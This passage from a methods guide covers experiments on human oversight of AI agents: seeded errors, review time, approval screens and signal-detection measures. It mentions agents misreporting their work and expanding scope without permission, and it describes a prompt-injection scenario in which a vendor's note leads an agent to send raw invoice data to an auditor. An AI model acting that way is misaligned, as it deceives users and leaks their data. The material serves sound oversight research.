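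The error rate also affects how far the results apply outside the laboratory. In the running example, participants with the checker catch 30 percent of errors instead of 50 percent, so they miss 1.4 times as many. Suppose users of a very reliable product catch only 10 percent of its errors without a checker. Even if a checker made them stop looking altogether, they would miss only 1.11 times as many. An experiment with frequent errors can therefore exaggerate the effect of laxer checking, because its participants check more carefully to begin with. A researcher with enough participants can test this by seeding one error for half of each group and two for the rest, then comparing the checker's effect at the two rates.

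### Which kind of error

Researchers can get ideas for which errors to seed from users' complaints. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected. They sorted these failures into 23 kinds. The table lists six of these kinds, each with a corresponding error for the running example.

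| Kind of failure | Share of reported failures | Version for the running example | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | 15.4% | The agent keeps working and never finishes | No, because everyone sees it and it costs only time |
| Instruction violation | 13.0% | The email mentions a discount that the instructions said to leave out | Yes |
| Execution misrepresentation | 10.3% | The agent reports filing 12 invoices but filed 11 | Yes |
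| Unsanctioned scope expansion | 7.5% | The agent also emails a second customer | Yes, if inspection shows every action |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | An email with one customer's details goes to another | Yes |
| Over-escalation | 1.2% | The agent asks for permission it doesn't need | No, because extra questions change how much participants review |

The shares don't measure how often these failures happen. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and two of the eight communities contributed more than half of the posts. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five kinds of failure and reported whether they had experienced them. How often a kind of failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation with how many of these users had experienced it (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1).

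The survey does support the use of silent errors. Across the 23 kinds of failure, users gave higher severity ratings to those they expected to be harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). Exposure of information, which includes the misaddressed email, had an estimated severity of 4.14 out of 5, although only one of the 14 people who rated it had experienced it. The survey measured how easily users expected to notice failures, not how often they detected them. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, but people can only report failures they noticed.

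The taxonomy has no category for ordinary slips, such as a wrong total, because Mittal and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent wasn't good enough at the task. Laban and colleagues fill part of this gap. In their benchmark, weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly corrupted content without deleting it. One wrong amount in a complete invoice is therefore a more believable error for a current agent than a missing page.

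Any kind of error the researcher chooses should suit both tasks in a pair. The misaddressed email and the misfiled invoice in the running example meet this condition because the participant has to compare a name in the result with a name in the instructions to catch either one.

### Where in the session

Human-factors researchers were placing failures at fixed points long before people delegated tasks to language models. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, identified it and suggested a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half of the students also experienced two *automation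 misses*, faults for which the aid raised no alarm. The experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit to make sure they noticed the misses. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly.

All students then worked for 100 minutes while 14 faults occurred in a set order. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. At the first miss, 80 percent of the students who had only heard about failures did not react in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced them. At the second miss, the figures were 22 and 18 percent.

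One live failure seems to have increased vigilance about as much as the earlier training had, whereas a warning alone had done little. The percentages come from only about ten people per group, but the first difference is statistically significant. In a delegation experiment, then, the first error shows how people check an agent that has always been right, while the second shows how they check one they may have caught making a mistake. Averaging the two would hide this difference, which is another reason to use a single error per session.

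The effect of experiencing an error was also limited to that kind of error. Students who had experienced misses looked at more of the system's readings while the aid was silent, but they were no better at questioning its diagnoses. About three quarters of the students in each group followed the wrong diagnosis for the last fault, and a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses but not watch for missing alarms. Participants who catch a misaddressed email may therefore start to check addresses without checking amounts any more carefully. A researcher who does seed two errors should decide in advance whether both will be of the same kind, because meeting the first may have little effect on how participants handle a different kind.

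Bowden and colleagues separated expectation from experience in a simulated air traffic control task. They used instructions to vary how reliable participants expected the automation to be, and the automation failed only once. Participants detected the failure better when they expected low reliability. Together with the spacecraft study, this suggests that a general warning has little effect, while a specific statement about reliability can have more. The wording about the agent's mistakes therefore deserves as much care as the wording about the checker.

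*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examines the use of two aids at once, also in simulated air traffic control. It concludes that a second, simpler aid could help people when the main automation fails, but could harm them if both fail at once. An error that the checker lets through is such a double failure. In the running example, participants never see the checker's verdict, so they can't take it as evidence that a particular result is correct. A product that puts a green tick on every result that passes the check would be more dangerous in this respect, and an experiment on it would have to show the tick.

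The timing of an error also affects whether participants notice it, because people become worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them. In one flight simulation, more participants detected a single automation failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. If the error always came in the same round, the result would apply only to that point in the session, and participants could warn each other about it. But allowing it in any round would mean that some participants met it before they had formed a habit of trusting or checking the agent.

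The running example therefore draws the error round from rounds 4 to 9, so everyone sees at least three correct results before the error and at least one round follows it. Leaving out the last round also protects the data from people who rush or quit near the end. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of people supervising a coding agent, both missing task outcomes were from the last task.

### How detectable

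The same study, *Looks Fine to Me*, shows how much depends on the particular error. In it, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, silently wrong code for another and visibly wrong code for the third. Automatic checks passed the silently wrong code but failed the visibly wrong code, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could move on. They knew the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

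Participants fixed the silent error in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (27.8 percent) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51.4 percent). Between rounds they saw the results of their first three solutions, so the improvement may come from that feedback, from practice or from suspicion. One participant who had failed a task thought that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterward. The agent's first attempt was wrong in two of every three tasks, an error rate that would make most people suspicious. This risk is a reason to withhold feedback on losses until the session is over.

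The differences between tasks were much larger than the difference between rounds. Each task's silent error reached 11 or 12 participants.

| Task | Silent error | Fixed by | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Joins classes that are back to back | 8% | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attended more than one | 25% | 4.08 |
| Report the status of gym machines | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 33% | 4.00 |
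| Order a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest made | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats upper and lower case as different | 50% | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

With 12 people per task, these percentages are rough, but the extremes clearly differ. The 95 percent interval runs from almost 0 to 38 percent for the class times and from 43 to 95 percent for the bills. People fixed 14 silent errors in each of the two sets of three tasks, so a researcher who compared only the sets would have thought the materials were well matched.

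Participants were usually confident even when they missed the silent error. They chose 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 such tasks where they rated their confidence. Average confidence was as high for the class times, where only one person in 12 fixed the error, as for the attendance lists. A researcher therefore can't find the hard errors by asking pilot participants how sure they are.

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent error, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But the main sequence of checks produced evidence that could reveal the error in only 35, often because participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five of these 35 cases, they misread the evidence. Programming skill seems to have helped, since beginners fixed 17 percent of silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although there were only six beginners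 and seven advanced programmers.

Participants fixed the silent error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. They seem to have become more alert after the visible failure and to have relaxed after a single success. However, the second figure comes from six people, and for them the silent error was always the last task of the round, so tiredness may have contributed. Overall, participants did about equally well whether the silent error came before or after the visible failure (39 and 40 percent). The result is only suggestive, but it is a reason to avoid visible errors in a delegation experiment and to log every accidental glitch, because either could change how people treat the seeded error.

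Similar differences appear in older research. A failure-detection review by MITRE, a US research organization, describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots made simulated landings. At comparable workloads, the pilots took longer to detect a failure in the plane's sideways control than one in its pitch.

#### Why detectability has to be tested beforehand

A hard error can hide a real change in behavior. If participants can't spot the error without inspecting the result, then

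*v* = *i* × *d*,

where *i* is the share who inspect it and *d* is the share of inspectors who recognize the error. Suppose that *d* is 0.8. The running example's *v* of 0.5 then means that 62.5 percent of participants inspect the result, and the lower *v* of 0.3 means that 37.5 percent do. If the researcher had chosen an error with a *d* of 0.08, the same loss of care would lower *v* only from 0.05 to 0.03. Participants would miss 2 percent more errors instead of 40 percent more, and the experiment would seem to show that the checker hardly affects checking.

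To study whether people check at all, it is best to use errors that participants can't see without inspecting the work but can spot fairly easily when they do. Results from such errors reveal little about tasks in which checking is itself difficult, as it was with the code. To cover those tasks, researchers can add a second set of harder errors and randomly assign each participant to one of the two sets.

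The pilot for *Looks Fine to Me* did not show the spread between tasks. It had six participants, and if they saw the same mix of conditions as everyone else, about two people saw each silent error. A better pilot separates *d* from *i* by making inspection compulsory. Each person reads 20 results, a few of them wrong, along with their instructions, and marks the results they would not release. With 40 people per error, the margin of error around a *d* of 80 percent is about 12 points. That is precise enough to discard errors that hardly anyone or nearly everyone recognizes, but matching two errors closely takes a larger sample. People who know they are looking for mistakes will probably find more than they would in an ordinary session, so the pilot gives an upper limit on *d*. A few dozen complete sessions can then show whether *v* has room to rise and fall.

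The experiment should use several errors even if one of them tests perfectly, because a result from a single error might not hold for any other. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns of a related problem in automated driving, where drivers who repeatedly meet the same few failures may become practiced at responding to them. The study instead varied the failures widely in how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. In the running example, each participant meets only one error and can't practice, so the experiment has to vary the errors between participants.

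### The schedule for the running example

Before each session, the program builds the participant's outcome table in five steps:

1. List every combination of an error round (4 to 9) and a checker decision (stop or let through). There are 12.
2. Keep a separate shuffled copy of this list for each group, and give each new participant the next entry. After 12 participants, shuffle again.
3. Take the task pair for the error round from a second shuffled list, which contains only pairs with errors that passed the pilot. Each group has its own copy of this list too. Fill the other nine rounds with random pairs.
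4. Mark both tasks in the error round as wrong and all other results as correct.
5. Save the table, with the time and the participant's number, before the first screen appears.

The second step keeps the error rounds balanced. If the program drew each participant's round separately, one group could by chance encounter its errors later than the other, and a difference in vigilance would look like an effect of the checker. The third step balances hard and easy errors in the same way. Saving the table first shows that nobody moved an error in response to a participant's behavior, and it keeps a record of the errors planned for people who quit before reaching them.

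The fourth step gives everyone the same exposure to errors, whichever task they delegate. If only the email were wrong, about 40 of 100 people without the checker and 60 of 100 with it would encounter the error. Comparing their catch rates would bring back the post-treatment selection that affected Yan's approval rates, because some of the 60 delegated the email only because they had the checker. Those people may be more careless than the rest, or more cautious but reassured by the checker. The two groups would also have different experiences of the agent's reliability from that round on.

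When both tasks are wrong, all 200 participants meet an error, and the researcher can compare the full groups. The comparison can still mislead if one kind of error is easier to recognize. Suppose participants catch 70 percent of filing errors and 50 percent of email errors, and the checker doesn't change how carefully they look. A group whose delegated tasks are 40 percent emails then catches 62 percent of its errors, and a group with 60 percent emails catches 58 percent. The 4-point gap comes entirely from the mix of tasks, so the researcher should use the pilot to find pairs in which both errors are about equally easy to recognize.

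Restricting the error to rounds 4 to 9 makes measured harm depend on when participants delegate. The chance of an error averages 10 percent over the session, but it is one in six in each of those rounds and zero in the others. A participant who delegates emails only in rounds 1 to 4 has a one-in-six chance that the error falls on an email, while someone who delegates the same number in rounds 7 to 10 has a one-in-two chance. If the checker makes people bolder from the start and participants without it catch up later, a count of wrong emails would miss part of the difference. The researcher can avoid this by calculating harm from the formula, using the number of irreversible tasks delegated over all ten rounds, an error rate of 0.1 and the catch rate observed in the error round.

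## Measuring review: time, evidence sought and errors caught

Each participant in the running example gets one seeded error, so the catch rate *v* is calculated from a single yes-or-no result per person, which doesn't show how they reviewed the work. Someone who releases a misaddressed email may have read it and overlooked the name, or may never have opened it. Someone who takes the email back may have spotted the mistake, or may take back everything. To distinguish these cases, the researcher also has to record how long each review lasts, what the participant opens, how often they refuse correct work and how sure they are.

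### When the clock starts and stops

*Review time* runs from the moment a participant can first see and act on the agent's result to their first decision about it. In the running example, the clock starts when the two-second check ends and the review screen appears, and it stops when the participant releases the result or takes the task back. If the participant is still busy with the other task when the agent finishes, the program delays the review screen so that time spent finishing that task isn't counted as review.

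Review time ends at the participant's first decision, even if it is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured verification time from an alarm to the participant's first repair order. Timing until the correct order would mix speed with accuracy, since everyone who made a mistake would also look slow. An earlier report on one of the same experiments, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, describes verification time as ending when the participant confirmed or vetoed the machine's advice, which is very close to responding to an approval prompt.

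Review time should exclude time spent on questions that follow the decision. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether a web agent's answers were correct and stopped timing when participants gave their verdict. They left out the time participants then spent rating their confidence and explaining themselves.

Some participants will leave the window during a review to answer a message or look something up. The browser can report this, so the program should store both *elapsed time*, which includes the absence, and *active time*, which doesn't. Active time is the better measure of effort in the running example because the review screen contains everything a participant needs. It would be the wrong measure for Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants could search the web freely and often redid the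 agent's task themselves, so leaving the page could be part of the review. Neither measure shows whether a participant used a phone while the review screen stayed open.

Some safeguards take time to set up before the first review. The standing rules in Yan's experiment had to be written first, and Yan included the writing time in the total. The researcher should report set-up time separately from review time, then add it to the session's total because the safeguard requires it. People set up the safeguard only once, so whether it saves time overall depends on the number of tasks. If writing rules takes 40 seconds and saves two seconds per task, a session takes 20 seconds longer with ten tasks and 20 seconds less with 30.

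Researchers usually analyze review times on a log scale because a few people take far longer than the rest. Suppose five reviews last 4, 6, 8, 12 and 120 seconds. Their mean is 30 seconds, which is longer than four of the five. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, about 12 seconds. A log scale also treats equal ratios as equal differences, so a checker that halves one person's review time from 20 to 10 seconds and another's from 8 to 4 has the same effect on both.

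The log scale exaggerates differences between very short times. The step from 0.2 to 2 seconds counts as much as the step from 2 to 20, so an accidental double-click can distort an average. The program can prevent this by ignoring clicks in the first half second. A company estimating how many staff hours reviewing will take still needs the ordinary mean, which it can multiply by the number of reviews to get the total.

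### Four approval screens compared

A shorter review can mean that the participant skipped checking or that the screen made checking easier. Both patterns seem to appear in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which participants approved or denied agent actions that can look harmless in isolation. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, so only the file's history reveals the problem.

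The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each of the four approval screens had 20 participants, and each participant decided on six harmful and six benign actions, for 960 decisions in total.

| Screen | What it shows | Harmful actions approved | Benign actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
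| Exact arguments | Also the precise details of the tool call | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | Also the user's original instructions and every earlier event, in order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Consequence display | The same facts as the log, with the action's combined effect in one statement | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

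Users of the plain prompt decided fastest but approved the most unsafe actions. The prompt was short and didn't give them enough information. Users of the consequence display also decided faster than users of the log, but they approved fewer harmful actions. A researcher who recorded only decision times would have ranked the plain prompt first.

The comparison between the log and the consequence display is the most informative because both contain the same facts. For the invoice, the consequence display reads, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and adds that sending the attachment would transfer those rows to the auditor. The display doesn't label this a violation, so the participant still has to compare the statement with the user's instructions, which appear on the same screen.

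After adjustment for task domain, workflow length and decision order, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the log, but the 95 percent interval includes zero (19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The intervals for benign approvals (1.7 points lower, from −10.9 to 7.5) and for correct answers to comprehension questions (5.1 points higher, from −4.1 to 14.8) also include zero. Decisions were 5.4 seconds faster with the consequence display, and only this interval excludes zero, though barely (0.1 to 11.0 seconds faster).

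The data are therefore compatible with a useful improvement and with none. Hossain and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not preregister it. They do not state whether the assignment to screens was random or when timing started and stopped. Half of the actions were harmful, far more than a real user would meet, and the volunteers had nothing to lose by approving a harmful action. The statements on the consequence display were always true, but in a separate test, the program that would supply them in a real product recognized 107 of 120 violations, so users would sometimes see a summary that leaves out the problem. Hossain and colleagues say that an experiment with wrong summaries is a necessary next step.

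The consequence display didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In these cases, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with either screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

### Better judgment or more refusals

Unsafe approvals fall when people get better at recognizing harmful actions, but they also fall when people refuse more actions of every kind. Someone who refuses every action catches every error but gets no use out of the agent. The researcher therefore has to report both the errors people catch and the correct actions they refuse.

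*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case, although its reviewers were five language models, not people. The models judged recommendations, some of which came with accounts of how an AI had checked its work. They caught at least 99 percent of the wrong recommendations, with or without an account. Judged by catch rate alone, the most suspicious model would have looked almost perfect, but the share of correct recommendations it rejected rose from 58 to 96 percent as the accounts became more detailed.

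*Signal detection theory* separates the ability to tell harmful actions from benign ones from the general tendency to refuse. It assumes that each action leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, and that harmful actions arouse more suspicion on average. The reviewer refuses whenever suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the average suspicion for harmful and for benign actions, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

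*d′* = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here, H is the share of harmful actions that the participant refuses and F the share of benign actions. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. With the plain prompt, participants refused 54 of 120 harmful actions and 10 of 120 benign ones. H is then 0.450 and F is 0.083, which gives

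*d′* = −0.13 − (−1.38) = 1.26 (before rounding)

*c* = −½(−0.13 − 1.38) = 0.75.

With the consequence display, participants refused 91 harmful and 17 benign actions, so H is 0.758 and F is 0.142:

*d′* = 0.70 − (−1.07) = 1.77

*c* = −½(0.70 − 1.07) = 0.19.

Hossain and colleagues do not report these figures, but their counts yield them for all four screens.

| Screen | Harmful actions refused | Benign actions refused | *d′* | *c* |
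|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence display | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

A positive *c* means that the reviewer leans toward approval. This lean shrinks from one screen to the next, so participants with more information seem to have become readier to refuse, as well as better at telling harmful actions from benign ones. The formulas give the effect of each change alone. If only sensitivity had risen, from 1.26 to 1.77, participants would have approved 45 percent of harmful actions instead of 55 percent, and refused 5 percent of benign ones. If only the criterion had moved, from 0.75 to 0.19, they would have approved 33 percent of harmful actions but refused 21 percent of benign ones. So more than half of the drop in unsafe approvals could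 have come from greater readiness to refuse.

The evidence for the change in criterion is also stronger. If all decisions are treated as independent, the difference in *d′* between the plain prompt and the consequence display is 0.52 with a margin of error of 0.54, while the difference in *c* is 0.57 with a margin of 0.27. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the true margins are probably wider. Neither *d′* nor *c* differs detectably between the log and the consequence display.

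In an experiment by Benk and Miller, 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. People who received an AI's recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while people who used an AI to explore the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds. Accuracy and sensitivity (*d′*) did not differ significantly between the designs. But people with a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present than people who had no AI, with a criterion 0.19 lower. The criterion for people who explored the evidence was 0.09 lower than for people who had no AI, which was not a significant difference. The two AI designs therefore differed in criterion by only about 0.10, although exploring the evidence took about 20 seconds longer.

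Papers also differ in what they count as the signal, so the same sign of *c* can mean opposite things in different papers. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, the signal is the theme, and in the table above it is a harmful action. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept an AI's advice makes *c* negative, whereas here a tendency to approve makes it positive.

No single criterion is right for every situation. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, a tendency to accept advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. For the running example, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

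*c\** = (1/*d′*) × ln[(correct results × cost of refusing one) / (wrong results × cost of releasing one)].

Nine of ten results are correct. If a wrong release is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the ratio is 1 and the best criterion is 0. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the ratio is 9, and someone with a *d′* of 1.64 should use a criterion of 1.34. A checker that stops half of the wrong releases halves their expected harm, which doubles the ratio. Participants who weigh the two mistakes sensibly will therefore refuse less often when they have a checker. A higher *c* in the checker group is evidence of risk compensation, but not of a mistake.

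#### One error per person

Researchers can calculate *d′* for each participant only if each one encounters several harmful and several benign actions. Even then, a participant who refuses every harmful action has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, which appears in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of actions for each type of action. With six harmful and six benign actions, the highest possible *d′* is then 2.93.

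In the running example, each participant meets only one wrong result, so the researcher has to calculate *d′* for the whole group. This group figure can mislead when some participants don't inspect results at all. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 62.5 percent of participants without the checker inspect a result, compared with 37.5 percent of those with it. In both groups, participants who inspect refuse 80 percent of wrong results and 8 percent of correct ones, while those who don't inspect release every result.

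| | Without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results refused | 50% | 30% |
| Correct results refused | 5% | 3% |
| *d′* for the whole group | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| *c* for the whole group | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| *d′* among inspectors | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The group's sensitivity falls even though nobody has become worse at recognizing errors. Comparing only the inspectors would be unreliable with real data, because the checker influences who inspects. The researcher needs to record directly what every participant looked at.

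### Evidence sought

*Evidence sought* is the share of the necessary information that a participant opened before deciding. The measure comes from process-control simulations, in which an operator supervises a largely automatic plant. In the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, engineering students used a version of the spacecraft simulation that Bahner and colleagues had used. They could check the automated aid's diagnoses against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it, and only for ten seconds.

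The researchers determined beforehand which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis. Simple faults required two readings and harder ones three or four. The most complex faults also required the student to intervene in the system and watch what happened. A student who opened three of the four necessary readings before sending a repair order scored 75 percent.

Over the session, students in the first experiment opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while they continued to open about 93.5 percent of the necessary ones. Without a definition of the necessary readings set in advance, a count of all clicks would have made the students look less careful over time, when they had mostly learned what they could skip. Students also completed a smaller share of the necessary checks when these took more effort, from 97.6 percent for the simplest faults to 91.1 percent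 for the most complex.

In this experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. The experimenters warned the students who had the aid that it was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

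Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to disprove it. Students who caught the error spent longer on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it continued at their usual pace.

The second experiment tested whether students had taken in the readings they opened. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after each of 88 students had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the diagnosis, and five of these had opened all the necessary readings. Four of the five could not correctly report the information that contradicted the diagnosis. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the diagnosis implied, when it had actually been much lower. The fifth knew about the contradiction but followed the diagnosis anyway. Among the 77 students who caught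 the error, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

Evidence sought is therefore a good measure of whether people went through the steps of checking, but not of whether they paid attention. Five students is a small number, and a wrong answer a moment later could also reflect poor memory. But the first experiment found the same pattern among more people, and the slower pace of the students who caught the error doesn't depend on memory.

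The second experiment also shows that review time is a poor substitute for this measure. In the groups with the longest sessions, students who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start later opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for students who had not, but verification time did not differ significantly. Across all four groups, 2 of the 44 students who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

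In the running example, checking an email requires two items: the email and the instructions, which contain the customer's name. The task list describes the email without the name, so participants can't rely on memory. The review screen shows both items as closed panels, and evidence sought is the share of panels opened, which can be 0, 50 or 100 percent. Opening panels takes slightly more work than checking in a product that shows everything at once, which may lower *v* in both groups. An eye tracker would avoid this, but it would limit the experiment to a laboratory and, judging by the nitrogen readings, people can look at something without taking it in.

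### Confidence scored against the outcome

A participant who misses an error but feels unsure may check again later or ask a colleague. One who feels certain won't. The *Brier score* measures how well stated confidence matches what happened:

B = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²,

where *p* is the stated probability of being right, *o* is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the sum runs over *n* decisions. Someone who is 90 percent sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Always answering 50 percent gives 0.25, and lower scores are better.

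Hossain and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.164 for the log and 0.143 for the consequence display, and conclude that confidence was better calibrated with the consequence display. But the score also improves when people make fewer mistakes. If everyone had stated a confidence equal to their group's accuracy, which was 77.5 percent with the log and 80.8 percent with the consequence display, the scores would have been 0.174 and 0.155. That difference of 0.019 is close to the observed difference of 0.021, so better decisions could account for nearly all of the improvement. To find out whether confidence became more informative, a researcher needs to compare confidence in right and wrong decisions.

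In the last of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a large technology company judged eight answers from a web agent, half of which were wrong. They reviewed four answers with the agent's *trace*, a record of its steps with screenshots. For the other four, they used a redesigned display that added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each with links to the evidence.

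Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the redesigned display and 271 seconds with the trace. This is a medium-sized effect, but the interval for the difference includes zero, and a reminder to finish after five minutes may have compressed the times. Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent with the redesign. Judging from the published averages, participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the redesign did not help them find more errors. The gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected when they had only the trace.

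Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed more:

| Participant's decision | Trace only | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the trace, participants who accepted a wrong answer were much less sure than those who accepted a correct one. With the redesigned display, this difference disappeared. A company that sends doubtful cases to a second reviewer could therefore have used people's confidence to select cases with the trace, but not with the redesigned display. The interval for the increase in false confidence barely excludes zero, and each figure for accepted wrong answers comes from only 11 decisions, so the result needs to be tested in a larger study.

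The cause may be how the researchers filled in the display. They relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as complete received a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks raised confidence.

In the running example, participants can estimate after each decision how likely it is, from 0 to 100 percent, that the agent's result was correct. Being asked may remind them that the agent makes mistakes and so raise *v* in both groups. The researcher can test for this by asking only a random half of each group.

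### A tired reviewer

Fatigue could make a safeguard worse the more often it asks for approval. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this possibility. A program gives each of an agent's proposed actions a risk score, lets the low scores run and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, is

*r*(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)],

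where ℓ is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review, and from the 65th onward stops only one dangerous action in five.

Sending this reviewer more actions means that fewer dangerous ones run unseen, but the reviewer also tires sooner and approves more of the dangerous ones that arrive late. The table shows what share of actions had to be sent for review to let through the least danger in Turan's simulation.

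| Capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation uses a real list of 125 actions, such as installing software or deleting files. Turan labeled them by hand, and a language model scored the less clear cases. No person acted as the reviewer, and Turan chose the simulated reviewer's capacity, rate of decline and floor of 20 percent without fitting them to observations of people. As Turan acknowledges, the result that more prompts can be less safe follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way.

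One of the assumptions also conflicts with the available data. Turan's model assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no errors, but participants with the plain prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved 55 percent of harmful actions in a session of only 12 decisions. Turan notes that real reviewers also err when fresh and claims only the shape of the curve, not its level. But a reviewer who starts out worse has less reliability to lose, so the penalty for extra prompts could be smaller than in the model.

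The running example can't test the model because ten reviews don't exceed even the smallest capacity in the table. An experiment to test it would need long sessions and would have to separate fatigue from trust, since people who have seen 80 correct results may check less without being tired. For example, all participants could watch the same 100 actions. Half would be asked to approve every action, and the rest only one in five, with the remaining actions running automatically. Both groups would see the same evidence of the agent's reliability but review different numbers of actions. If seeded errors appeared only among the actions that both groups were asked to approve, the difference in catch rates would measure the effect of the extra prompts.

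### What the running example logs

The program writes one record per round. It stores raw events with their times because the researcher can calculate every measure from them, and storing only the measures would lose the events.

| The program logs | The researcher uses it for |
|---|---|
| Group, round, task pair, delegated task, planned result and checker's decision | Knowing what there was to catch, and the task-choice measure |
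| When the review screen appears and when the participant first decides | Elapsed review time |
| When the participant leaves the window and returns | Active review time |
| When the participant opens and closes each panel | Evidence sought and time per item |
| Whether the participant releases the result or takes it back | Errors caught and correct results refused |
| Time spent redoing a task after taking it back | The cost of refusing |
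| Stated chance that the result was correct, for half of the participants | Brier score, and confidence in right and wrong decisions |
| Messages to the agent and uses of the fallback reply | Finding rounds in which the simulation may have influenced the review |
| What the mock mail server or folder finally contains | The actual loss |

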